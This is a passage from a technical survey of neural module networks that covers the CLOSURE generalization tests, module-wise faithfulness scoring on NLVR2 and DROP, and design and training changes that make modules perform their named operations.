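If modules do the jobs they are named for, they should also work in programs that training never included. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) tested this in *CLOSURE* with new questions about CLEVR pictures. Some CLEVR questions contain matching phrases such as "the same size as the cube", and others contain "or", but none contain both. CLOSURE has seven types of question that put matching phrases in new places, with 3,600 test questions of each type.

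The researchers tested Johnson and colleagues' network, which they call Tensor-NMN, and a new design called Vector-NMN. They gave both networks the gold programs. The table, which uses simplified examples, compares accuracy on each question type with accuracy on the most similar questions in CLEVR's style.

| Example of the question type | Tensor-NMN: similar questions | Tensor-NMN: CLOSURE | Vector-NMN: similar questions | Vector-NMN: CLOSURE |
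|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cube the same size as the thing left of the sphere? | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Is there a cube left of the thing that is the same size as the sphere? | 98.3% | 79.3% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Is the thing that matches the sphere in size the same colour as the cube? | 99.2% | 90.7% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| As above, but with "the cube left of the cylinder" | 98.9% | 91.2% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
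| What colour is the thing left of the sphere and the same size as the cube? | 99.0% | 64.9% | 98.1% | 86.3% |
| How many things are spheres, or cubes the same size as the cylinder? | 94.4% | 44.8% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| How many things are left of the sphere, or the same size as the cube? | 93.1% | 47.9% | 89.9% | 88.6% |

Tensor-NMN lost accuracy on six of the seven types, most on the two with "or". The correct answer to those questions was always 1, 2 or 3, in roughly equal proportions, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Vector-NMN came close to its usual accuracy on every type except the one with "and".

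The gold programs matter because parsers also fail on these questions. Vector-NMN scored 64.9% on the first type with "or" when it used programs from a trained parser, and 91.5% when it used the gold programs. With a correct program, a wrong answer must come from the executor. The pictures are of the same kind as in training, and every operation in the program is familiar. If each module did its named job for any valid input, a new order of modules would make little difference. A fall of 50 points therefore suggests that Tensor-NMN's modules depend on which other modules surround them, although the score isn't enough to identify which module is at fault.

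This is compatible with the good masks that Liu and colleagues obtained from a similar network, because they tested familiar kinds of program. In a hypothetical example, the same-size module leaves a trace of the reference object in its tensor. The modules that follow it in CLEVR can learn to ignore the trace. The "or" module never follows it there, so it has not been trained to ignore the trace and may add the reference object to the count.

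### Is the width of the tensors to blame?

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this kind of dependence arises because a large tensor has room for information that the next module isn't meant to use. In Vector-NMN, each module therefore reduces its output to a single vector by keeping only the largest value of each feature across the picture, which leaves much less room for such information. Every module also receives the picture directly, so earlier modules don't have to pass it on.

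In a review of the field, *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, Berlot-Attwell (2021) objected that the two designs differ in more than width. Vector-NMN's modules share most of their parameters, have a different internal structure and receive the image at every step. Any of these differences could explain the better results. Berlot-Attwell suggested testing other networks with small intermediate outputs, such as TbD-net.

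Bahdanau and colleagues address part of this objection in an appendix to the CLOSURE paper. In one experiment, they gave every Tensor-NMN module access to the picture. In another, they kept most of Vector-NMN's design, including the shared parameters, but left out the reduction to a vector. Both networks still did worse on CLOSURE than on similar CLEVR questions, which suggests the reduction is important.

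These experiments don't isolate the effect of width, however. The reduction also discards the grid, so it changes the kind of information passed between modules as well as the amount. The second network also fed each output into the next module in a different way, and it was already weaker on ordinary CLEVR questions, with 94.8% accuracy compared with 98.0% for Vector-NMN.

Later results show that vectors alone are not enough. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) reports a version of Vector-NMN that also splits the part that first processes the picture into separate modules. This version scored 65.8% on the questions with "and", about the same as Tensor-NMN, and did worse than the original Vector-NMN on all seven question types. The same change improved generalization on other datasets, which a later section covers.

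### What the CLEVR studies left unmeasured

The CLEVR studies show that modules trained without correct masks can learn to select the right objects almost every time, as TbD-net's did. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee that modules select the right objects or work in new programs. Tensor-NMN answered 97.9% of ordinary CLEVR questions correctly but failed on most of CLOSURE.

None of these studies scored every step of a network trained only to answer questions. They didn't check the outputs of counting and comparison modules, or the vectors that Vector-NMN's modules produce. Vector-NMN's good results on CLOSURE show that its modules can work in new orders, but a person can't tell from its cube filter's output which objects it selected. Subramanian and colleagues wrote in 2020 that earlier work on module networks had examined intermediate outputs only qualitatively. That leaves out the scores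 from TbD-net and CLEVR-Ref+, though those covered only modules whose outputs researchers could turn into masks.

The studies also provide little evidence about language leaks, in which a module picks up information from the question's wording that its own step shouldn't use. In Tensor-NMN, TbD-net and Vector-NMN, a module such as `filter[brown]` never receives the words of the question, so it can't learn from them that the question is about cubes. Stack-NMN's modules do receive context-dependent word vectors, but nobody tested whether these caused its poor masks. Such leaks are more likely with natural photographs and text, where researchers needed human annotations to score module outputs.

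## How is module faithfulness measured, and what did the measurements find?

Photographs and Wikipedia passages have no scene files like CLEVR's, so people have to mark the correct module outputs by hand. Subramanian and colleagues did this for NLVR2 and DROP. They introduced the term module-wise faithfulness for the degree to which each module in a trained network performs the operation it is named for. They measured it by comparing module outputs with what a person would expect. If `find[dogs]` returns anything other than all the dogs, a reader can't predict the network's intermediate results from the program, so the program does not explain the answer faithfully.

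For NLVR2, experts annotated 536 examples from the development set by drawing boxes around the objects that each find, filter, with-relation and relocate module in the gold program should return. With-relation keeps objects that stand in a given relation to others, and relocate moves from an object to something connected with it, such as from a dog to its tongue. The annotations leave out the count module, although some versions of the network have to learn it. For DROP, the researchers labelled 215 development questions with gold programs and the spans of text that each module should select. In both the image and text experiments, the researchers gave the networks the gold programs when scoring their modules.

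### Scoring boxes in photographs

The network chooses among boxes that an object detector proposes, while the annotators drew theirs freely, so the two rarely coincide. The metric therefore treats a proposed box and an annotated box as aligned if their overlap, measured as intersection over union, is above 0.5. A module selects a proposed box if it gives that box a probability above 0.5. The scores are then:

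- precision = selected boxes that align with an annotated box ÷ all selected boxes
- recall = annotated boxes that align with a selected box ÷ all annotated boxes
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In an invented photograph of two dogs, the detector proposes four boxes:

| Proposed box | Overlap with the annotated dog | Probability from find[dogs] |
|---|---|---|
| First dog, tight fit | 0.8 | 0.9 |
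| First dog, loose fit | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| First dog's head | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Second dog | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The module selects the first three boxes. Two of them align with a dog, so precision is 2/3. The selected boxes align with only one of the two dogs, so recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.57. The metric counts the head as an error, so it would penalize a find module that marks heads even if the module got every count right.

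Precision counts proposed boxes and recall counts annotated ones. Subramanian and colleagues kept the two counts separate because several proposed boxes can lie on one object. If five boxes aligned with a single dog, dividing the five proposed boxes by the one annotated box would give a recall of 5. The researchers also saw no clear reason to prefer a module that selects all five boxes over one that selects only the best.

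They computed these scores for each example and then averaged them. A perfect score is impossible because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box for an annotated object. A module that made the best possible choice among the proposed boxes would get a precision of 1, a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.89.

### Accurate answers from inaccurate modules

The basic image network, which uses the flexible Layer-count module, judged 71.2% of the NLVR2 sentences correctly. LXMERT, the conventional network it builds on, scored 71.7%, and guessing would score about 50%. The basic network's overall faithfulness F1 was 0.11.

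| Module | Basic network's F1 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| find | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| filter | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| with-relation | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| relocate | 0.27 | 0.75 |

The find module scored worst, although it performs the simplest task and the other modules depend on it. Each module's row covers only the examples whose programs contain that module, so small differences between rows mean little.

Average precision and average recall were both 0.39. If both had been 0.39 on every example, F1 would also have been 0.39. The much lower F1 means that high precision and high recall mostly occurred on different examples. The modules probably selected too few boxes in some examples and far too many in others. When the researchers pooled the boxes from all examples, precision was 0.069, so about 93 of every 100 selected boxes were wrong.

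The score also depends on how one combines the results. Subramanian and colleagues report three alternatives to their main method:

| Scoring method | Basic network's F1 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Average over examples (main method) | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Pool all boxes, then compute F1 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Average over single uses of a module, each photograph separately | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, without penalties for near misses | 0.25 | 0.89 |

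Scoring each use of a module separately more than triples the faithfulness score. A likely reason is that many uses involve a photograph without the relevant object, where returning nothing is correct. The main method combines both photographs, so these easy cases aren't scored separately.

The last method leaves out any selected box that touches an annotated object but doesn't overlap it enough to align. In the example with the two dogs, leaving out the head would raise precision to 1 and F1 to 0.67. For the basic network, average precision rose from 0.39 to 0.59, so many of its wrong boxes at least touched a correct object. This is weak evidence that the module was responding to that object, because the boxes that annotators drew for find cover 19% of the photograph on average, and even a badly placed box will often touch one.

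An F1 of 0.11 therefore doesn't mean "11% faithful". The comparison between networks is more reliable. Under all four methods, the basic network had the lowest overall score of the six versions tested, and the same redesigned version, which scored 0.47 under the main method, had the highest. To check whether this gap was due to chance, the researchers randomly swapped the two networks' scores on individual examples, repeating this 100,000 times. Fewer than one in a thousand trials produced a gap as large as the real one.

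### Rare, small and shapeless objects

Some low faithfulness scores come from poor object recognition. The find module averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. These figures appear to come from a redesigned network, since the basic one averaged only 0.12 for find. A network trained on few images of safety pins may fail to detect one even if its find module has learned to search for the named object.

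Other low scores partly reflect the annotation. Water, grass and ground have no clear outline, so an annotator and a detector may draw very different boxes around the same area. Small objects are difficult because the same shift in position reduces overlap more for small boxes. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 10 pixels, their intersection over union is 0.82. For boxes of 20 by 20 pixels, the same offset gives 0.33, which is too low for them to count as aligned.

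The annotated boxes for relocate cover 7% of the photograph on average, and its typical targets include tongues and spots. This may explain why relocate has both the lowest ceiling and low scores across the networks. The ceiling accounts for objects that have no aligned box, but not for the precision a module loses by selecting a slightly misplaced box.

Some of the automatically derived gold programs are also flawed. For "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended", the program looks for brown dogs twice and then uses with-relation to connect a dog with its own tongue, when checking for the extended tongue would have been enough. Subramanian and colleagues found most programs correct, but they note that programs like this one make learning harder by using modules in degenerate ways. Some sentences also require comparisons that the modules can't express, such as whether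 two desserts are "virtually identical".

### Scoring words in a passage

In the text network, a module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. The metric adds up the probability on each correct span, takes the logarithm, and sums over the spans:

I = −Σ log(probability on the span)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a passage mentions two field goals, and `find[field goal]` assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first and 0.05 to the second. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.11 + 3.00, or about 3.10. Assigning 0.5 to each gives 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.39.

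An even split is the best possible output for two spans, yet its score isn't zero. For N separate spans, the probabilities can add up to at most 1, and the score is lowest when each span gets 1/N. The lowest possible score is therefore N ln N:

| Correct spans | Best possible score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 8.05 |
| 8 | 16.64 |

Lower scores are better, but a module that marks five field goals perfectly scores 8.05, while one that puts only 1% of its probability on another question's single correct span scores 4.61. One badly missed span can also dominate the total, since a span with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8. Subtracting N ln N and dividing by N, where N is the number of correct spans, would remove most of the dependence on N, but the published figures don't include this correction.

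The basic text network, trained without labels for module outputs, got an answer F1 of 65.3 on DROP with programs from its own parser. Its overall faithfulness score on the annotated questions was 11.2.

| Modules | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| find | 13.7 |
| filter | 16.9 |
| relocate | 1.5 |
| find-max-num and find-min-num | 2.2 |
| find-num and find-date | 13.0 |

Part of the gap between relocate and find comes from the formula, because relocate usually has to return one detail, such as a kicker's name, while find often has to return several events. The scores alone therefore don't show that relocate works much better. If relocate had exactly one correct span each time, a score of 1.5 would correspond to a typical probability of only about 0.22 on that span.

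Subramanian and colleagues don't report the best possible score for their 215 questions, so it isn't clear how far 11.2 is from perfect. Networks can still be compared fairly on the same questions, because the minimum score is the same for each. For instance, extra training on number and date outputs lowered the overall score to 6.5.

Comparisons across papers are riskier. In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) used the same annotations and a similar metric, and reported an overall score of 46.3 for their basic network. This score probably isn't comparable with 11.2, although it looks four times worse. It can't be an average of their scores for individual module types, because none of those exceeds 30.6. They probably added up the scores of all the modules in a program. Their score for find alone was 14.3, close to the earlier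 network's 13.7.

### Does matching human annotations make a module faithful?

Research on explaining language models often uses "faithful" in a stricter sense. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. They consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful especially dangerous, for example when a judge relies on a model's explanation of why a defendant may reoffend.

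They advise against using human ratings to test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need an explanation. They also oppose tests based on whether explanations help people spot a model's errors, like the one Hu and colleagues ran on Stack-NMN. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to recognize wrong answers, though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

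Their advice also rules out judging explanations against labels that people provide as correct answers. An explanation of a model that reasons badly should expose the bad reasoning, but comparison with human labels would penalize it for doing so. Module-wise faithfulness is measured by such a comparison. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of explanation methods, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) likewise argue that agreement with human annotations tests only plausibility, unless one assumes that models reason as people do. Yet in the same survey they accept Subramanian and colleagues' results as evidence that modules fail to perform their intended functions.

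Both positions can be right, because a module network offers two explanations. One is the program, which implies that `find[dogs]` returns all the dogs. Human labels showing where the dogs are are needed to work out what output the program predicts. The other is the set of outputs that the modules actually produced. If `find` returns one dog out of two, showing that output accurately records what the module passed on, even though its score is poor.

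The metric therefore measures how accurately modules perform their named tasks, which is a narrower question than whether the program describes the network's reasoning. A find module that doesn't recognize a safety pin may get the same low score as one that also does the filtering assigned to the filter module, but the program misdescribes only the second module's task. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking the pattern of errors. For example, if the program should find dogs and then filter for black ones, the check is whether find misses dogs at random or only those that aren't black.

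Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's arguments support measuring module faithfulness. First, they warn that calling a design "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. The basic image network, for example, has a readable design, but its modules did not do what their names suggest. Second, they expect perfect faithfulness to remain a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure degrees of it instead. Subramanian and colleagues present their scores as one way to do this.

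### Changing an output to see whether the answer follows

High scores can also mislead, because a module can score well even when its output has no effect on the answer. For example, find might mark three dogs perfectly while Layer-count ignores its probabilities and estimates the number from the visual features. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar possibility for a program that compares two counts, where the compare module could work out the answer without using either count. A good score for find is therefore more informative in a network whose count module only adds up probabilities.

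One way to check is to replace a module's output and see whether the final answer changes as expected. For example, `count(find[dogs])` should return 3 for a photograph of three dogs and one cat. If `count` is given the output of `find[cats]` instead, the answer should change to 1 if `count` relies on its input. If it stays at 3, `count` is getting its information elsewhere. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) calls such a swap an interchange intervention. It makes the same swap in a simple algorithm that the network may be following and checks whether the network and the algorithm behave alike.

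*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses a graded version called interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. In a module network, the program could serve as the algorithm. The test could avoid human labels by checking whether the answer after the swap equals the network's own answer to `count(find[cats])`. Subramanian and colleagues compared outputs with annotations but did not run such tests.

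Later researchers have run these tests on other models with named intermediate steps. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into an answer. In one task, the model fills in a true-or-false rubric for a chemistry answer and then gives a grade, which should be the weighted sum of the rubric items. The researchers first checked whether the grade matched the model's own rubric, then changed rubric entries and checked whether the grade changed accordingly.

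Somov and colleagues recorded how often a model's answer agreed with its own structure, and how often it agreed both before and after the edit. Averaged over the twelve models, the second rate was 18 to 24 percentage points lower than the first on three of the four tasks and 7 points lower on the other. The largest drop was for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model tracing the steps of a short program. Its answer agreed with its trace in 74% of cases before the edit, but in only 16% both before and after. Somov and colleagues think that capable models compute the result directly from the code instead of using the trace. This is like a count module that ignores the output of find. All twelve models were open, some were quite small, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off.

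A model may also fail the test because it tries to use the edited rubric but adds up the items incorrectly. When a separate tool did the calculation, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. The researchers attribute much of the original gap to such calculation difficulties, except on the code task, where they see the improvement as evidence of active bypassing.

Faithfulness can also be tested through a model's behaviour, without examining any intermediate step. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asks models that handle images and text to predict their answers to different inputs, for example with the picture removed, and then supplies those inputs. A prediction counts as faithful if it matches what the model does, even if the model's answer is wrong. This follows Jacovi and Goldberg's advice about human labels, but the paper acknowledges Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests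 establish only self-consistency.

Concept bottleneck models are closer to module networks. They predict concepts that people have named, such as features of a bird, then use these to predict a label. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the model relies on what the concepts mean, its labels should become more accurate. As the researchers corrected more concepts, the accuracy of one of the models in the comparison rose, then levelled off and fell slightly.

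The paper links such failures to leakage, where a concept's value carries extra information about the label. Early in training, for example, the values for "athletic performance" differed by predicted label even though the model still detected the concept poorly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds what the true concepts alone allow. If the true concepts allow 80% accuracy and the model reaches 88%, the leakage is 8 percentage points. The probabilities that the find module passes on could carry hidden information in the same way.

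*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that several designs that allow leakage respond to corrected concepts as well as or better than models with very little leakage. This happens when the correction leaves the leaked information intact and the model stores each concept's own information in a well-defined place. A module's output could therefore contain information beyond what its name describes and still control the answer in the right way.

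Lyu and colleagues point out that interventions may produce inputs unlike the model's training data, and that changing one item at a time misses the combined effects of several items. For example, if two boxes cover the same dog and the count module treats overlapping boxes as one object, removing either box may leave the count unchanged, although the module uses both.

An intervention alone also cannot establish that a concept's name is right. In Marconato and colleagues' driving example, the network swaps pedestrians and red lights. It would still pass an intervention test, because switching on its "red light" concept makes the car stop. To discover that this concept responds to pedestrians, someone has to compare it with what is on the road.

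## Which designs and training signals make modules do their named jobs?

The two main approaches are to change the network so that a module can't easily do another module's work and to add training signals for what the modules return. Subramanian and colleagues tried both approaches on photographs and on text and scored the modules each time, so their experiments are the most direct evidence of what works.

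### Weaker counting modules

Every NLVR2 program counts something near its end. The basic network's Layer-count module can count from visual features without using the find module's output, and that network reached 71.2% accuracy but a faithfulness F1 of 0.11.

Sum-count, the version that only adds up the box probabilities, has no parameters, so training can correct errors only by changing other modules, such as find and filter. Faithfulness rose to 0.28, while accuracy fell to 68.4%.

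Sum-count also makes mistakes, because the detector often proposes several boxes for one object. If three boxes cover the same dog and find gives each a probability of 0.9, the total is 2.7 dogs. Low probabilities add up too, so twenty boxes at 0.05 count as one object. To get a total of 1 from three boxes on one dog, find has to give one box a probability near 1 and the others near 0, or give each about a third. The faithfulness metric ignores boxes with a probability of 0.5 or less, so it would record the dog as missed if each box got a third. This may be why Sum-count raised average precision from 0.39 to 0.49 but lowered average recall from 0.39 to 0.31.

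Graph-count is a compromise that Subramanian and colleagues took from earlier work. It treats the boxes as points in a graph and learns to merge those that overlap heavily and ignore those with low probabilities. It has fewer than 300 parameters and doesn't receive the visual features, so it can't recognize objects itself. Its faithfulness was also 0.28, and its accuracy of 69.6% recovered 1.2 of the 2.8 points that Sum-count had lost.

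### Hiding the rest of the sentence

Changing the count module does not stop find from picking up "black" through the contextualized representation of "dogs". To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the words a module shouldn't use, then computed the module's input with LXMERT, the network that processes words and boxes together. For "All the dogs are black", the input to find[dogs] then depends on "dogs" and the pictures, but not on "black".

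Adding this to Graph-count raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy to 67.3%. Average recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51 and precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, so the modules found more of the right objects but also selected more wrong boxes. The new version selected the llamas in the picture where find[llamas] had selected nothing.

The loss of accuracy is understandable, because context also helps a network interpret words. In a hypothetical sentence about a baseball player, a find module that receives only the word "bat" might look for the animal. The method also requires knowing which words to hide. Here the gold programs specified the words for each module, but a trained parser may spread its weights over the whole sentence. Subramanian and colleagues used this method only in the image network.

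### Teaching find and filter with labelled boxes

Neither change provides information about which boxes are correct. Subramanian and colleagues therefore pretrained find and filter on GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs, with programs and hand-drawn boxes around the objects. They used questions such as "Are there any red cars?", which need only these two learned modules.

They labelled a proposed box positive if its intersection over union with a correct box was above 0.75, and negative if it was below 0.25. Boxes in between, such as one covering half a car, got no label. The training loss rewarded correct answers as well as high probabilities for positive boxes and low ones for negative boxes. After this pretraining, they trained the network on NLVR2 as before, without labels for module outputs.

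Pretraining raised the faithfulness of the Graph-count network from 0.28 to 0.36 and left its accuracy at 69.6%. Combining pretraining with hidden words gave the best faithfulness of all:

| Image network | Answer accuracy | Precision | Recall | Overall F1 | find F1 | relocate F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
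| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, hidden words | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Graph-count, pretraining | 69.6% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

Hiding words and pretraining work better together than separately. Hiding words raised faithfulness by 0.05 without pretraining and by 0.11 with it, and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points without pretraining and by 0.9 with it. This is probably because a module that receives only the word "dogs" has to recognize dogs by their appearance, and the labelled boxes train it directly to do this.

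Subramanian and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal. The most faithful version scored 2.5 points lower than the Layer-count network. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy, so the loss is roughly an eighth of the Layer-count network's advantage over guessing.

Relocate did not benefit under the main scoring method, with an F1 of 0.27 in the Layer-count network and 0.21 in the most faithful one. Its F1 rises from 0.05 to 0.11 when the boxes from all examples are pooled, but falls from 0.50 to 0.43 when each use of the module is scored separately. Relocate received no training of its own from the GQA questions.

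### Labels for numbers and dates

For text, Gupta and colleagues automatically labeled some module outputs. For the question "How many yards was the longest touchdown?", find-num should return the lengths of all the touchdowns, but training on the answer alone can teach it to return only the longest. Their procedure finds every mention of "touchdown" in the passage, assumes that the number closest to each mention is that touchdown's length, and trains find-num to return all of these numbers. A similar rule matches events with the nearest dates.

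These labels are sometimes wrong, because the nearest number may be a score or a player's age. They covered few questions and raised answer F1 only slightly, from 71.8 to 73.1 in a network that used a GRU (a small text-processing network trained from scratch) and from 76.3 to 77.4 in one that used BERT (a larger network pretrained on a lot of text).

The effect on the modules was larger. Subramanian and colleagues scored several versions of their text network on DROP. In this table, lower faithfulness scores are better:

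| Text network | Answer F1 | Overall faithfulness | find | filter | find-num and find-date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gold programs in training | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| No gold programs, no extract-answer module | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Programs for 4,000 questions | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| Programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
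| Programs, labels for number and date outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 7.6 |

The labels for numbers and dates made the modules more faithful and also raised answer F1 slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7, so greater faithfulness doesn't always reduce accuracy. The find module's faithfulness score improved from 13.7 to 7.6 (lower is better), even though the labels were for the modules that run after it. Find-num can return the lengths of all the touchdowns only if find marks all of them, so training find-num on the labels also corrects find.

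Supplying programs, by contrast, didn't make the modules more faithful. The network with programs for 4,000 questions answered better than the first network in the table, but its faithfulness score was worse. The comparison may not be exact, because Subramanian and colleagues don't state whether the two networks had the same set of modules. Still, the result fits what Gupta and colleagues say in their later work on paired examples, that a gold program supervises how the modules are arranged but not what they output.

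### Keeping numbers near their events

Gupta and colleagues' reward for looking near the event needs no labels at all. They added it because, in early experiments, their number, date and relocate modules often put high weights on distant words. For find-num, the loss is

loss = −Σᵢ log(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ)

Here i runs over all the words in the passage, and Aᵢⱼ is the probability that find-num assigns to number j when it starts from word i. The inner sum includes only numbers within ten words of word i. The date and relocate modules have similar terms, and training adds all three to the usual loss.

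Suppose find-num starts from the word "goal" in "a 38-yard field goal" and assigns a probability of 0.2 to the 38 and 0.8 to a number in another paragraph. If 38 is the only number within ten words of "goal", the word contributes −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. Raising the probability of 38 to 0.9 reduces this to 0.11. If there are several numbers within ten words, the loss doesn't favour any of them, so the module has to learn from the answers which one is right.

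The proximity loss had a much larger effect on answers than the number and date labels. The GRU network scored 73.1 F1 with the loss and 57.3 without it, and the BERT network didn't train successfully without it. The loss assumes that writers put numbers and dates close to the events they describe, which fits football reports well. If a passage gives a date two sentences before the event, the loss pushes the date module towards the wrong text. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect only on answers, so it is unclear how much closer the loss brought the modules to their named jobs.

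### Giving modules correct inputs

Labels for a module's output are less useful if the module receives bad input. A filter module can't learn to keep the black dogs if the find module has passed it only lamp posts. Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, addressed this in a module network for GQA. Early in training, each module usually receives the correct output of the previous step instead of the network's own. The probability of this substitution falls with each epoch, so the network gradually learns to work with its own results.

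Each module also has its own loss, which compares its output with the correct one. When a correct input replaces an earlier module's output, the gradient from the later module's loss doesn't reach the earlier module. This should make it harder for the earlier module to learn part of the later one's job. These substitutions become rarer as training continues, so gradients pass between modules more often.

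The method needs correct outputs for many steps, and even GQA doesn't have them for every module. Aissa and colleagues had to match the annotated boxes to their detector's boxes, taking either the one with the greatest overlap or all those above a threshold. They evaluated the network by its answers and by looking at example pictures, but didn't score the modules across the dataset.

### Which modules to include

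When Subramanian and colleagues removed the black-box extract-answer module from the text network trained without gold programs, the faithfulness score improved from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better), and so did the scores of all the module types they report. But answer F1 fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

They also tested what happens when useful modules are missing. Without sorting and comparison modules, the faithfulness score (lower is better) was 8.4, which they describe as a significant deterioration. That is worse than the 6.5 of the network that had number and date labels, but better than the 11.2 of the network without them. It is unclear from the published results whether the reduced network had the labels. The clearest evidence that missing operations distort other modules is therefore their example of a find module that missed a 2-yard touchdown run.

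Gupta and colleagues describe a related problem with questions that no available program can answer. For example, "Which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes?" requires a separate count for each player, and their network had no module for this. If such a question is in the training data, the parser still outputs some program, and training pushes that program's modules to produce the right name. Gupta and colleagues write that this makes the modules worse at their intended operations, and they left most such questions out of their main experiments.

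On the full DROP development set, which contains many such questions, their network scored 7.4 F1 points below MTMSN, the strongest conventional model they tested. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the network's mistakes to missing kinds of reasoning and only some to modules that ran incorrectly, for instance when `find` marked the wrong text, so the gap doesn't directly measure the damage to the modules. Measuring that damage would require training the same network with and without the unsuitable questions and comparing its modules on the suitable ones, and they report no such test.

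For a dataset like DROP, designers can add a black-box module and lose faithfulness, leave out some questions, or keep designing new modules. Gupta and colleagues point out that the last option has limits too, because it isn't always clear what an interpretable module for a given kind of reasoning would look like. One of their examples is "How many points did the packers fall behind during the game?", which requires the other team's points but doesn't mention them.

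### Counting in passages

Counting remained a weak point for Gupta and colleagues' network, even on the selected questions. The network scored 55.7 F1 on the counting questions, compared with 61.6 for MTMSN, but did better than MTMSN on four of the other five question types.

Sum-count would not work here, because the weights on a passage's words always add up to 1, however many events the find module has marked. The count module has to count separate stretches of marked text instead. For the weights 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, it should return 2, because the two adjacent weights of 0.3 belong to one event.

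Gupta and colleagues used another small GRU for counting and trained it in advance on artificial examples. Each example had 200 to 600 positions, with up to nine highlighted stretches of 5 to 15 words and some random noise. This pretraining helped, but later training was still unstable, and the network beat MTMSN on counting questions in only some of its runs. They blame the weak training signal from an answer that is only a number and the difficulty of turning word weights into a distribution over counts.

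### What intermediate labels are worth

Dua, Singh and Gardner (2020), in *Benefits of Intermediate Annotations in Reading Comprehension*, compared spending money on labels for intermediate steps with spending it on more questions. They paid crowd workers to highlight the parts of a DROP passage needed to answer a question, such as all the touchdown passes that a question asks to count. Each annotation cost about 10 cents, and they put the price of a new question with its answer at 40 cents.

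They then trained conventional reading systems to predict the highlighted words as well as the answer. One loss compared the predicted words with the annotation, and another discouraged the system from highlighting too much. A system trained on $7,000 of data, with 2% of that spent on annotations, scored 1.7 F1 points higher than one trained on $10,000 of questions alone. At these prices, $7,000 buys about 17,150 questions and 1,400 annotations, and $10,000 buys 25,000 questions. The best share to spend on annotations was about 2% of the budget, enough to annotate roughly a tenth of the questions. Spending too large a share reduced performance because it left too few questions.

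The annotations also made the systems rely less on common answers. In DROP, 18% of the training answers are 1, 2 or 3. Dua and colleagues trained a system on 10,000 questions with answers from 0 to 9 and tested it on questions where these answers were equally frequent. It scored 24.6 F1. Another $250 worth of questions raised this to 25.5, and $250 worth of annotations raised it to 28.1.

The experiments show that a few intermediate labels can improve answers, but they don't measure faithfulness, because the systems were not module networks and nothing in their design made the answer depend on the predicted highlights. A module network could use such labels more directly, because the highlighted text is close to what its find and filter modules should return.

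### One labelled example per concept

Research on reasoning shortcuts has produced a method that needs even fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start with as little as one labelled image for each concept, such as one handwritten 3. A neural network turns each image into a vector, and the average vector of a concept's labelled examples becomes its prototype. The network then classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype:

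Pr(concept c) = exp(−d_c²) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ²)

where d_c is the distance from the image's vector to the prototype of concept c, and the sum runs over all the competing concepts. If the squared distances to the prototypes of 3, 8 and 5 are 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

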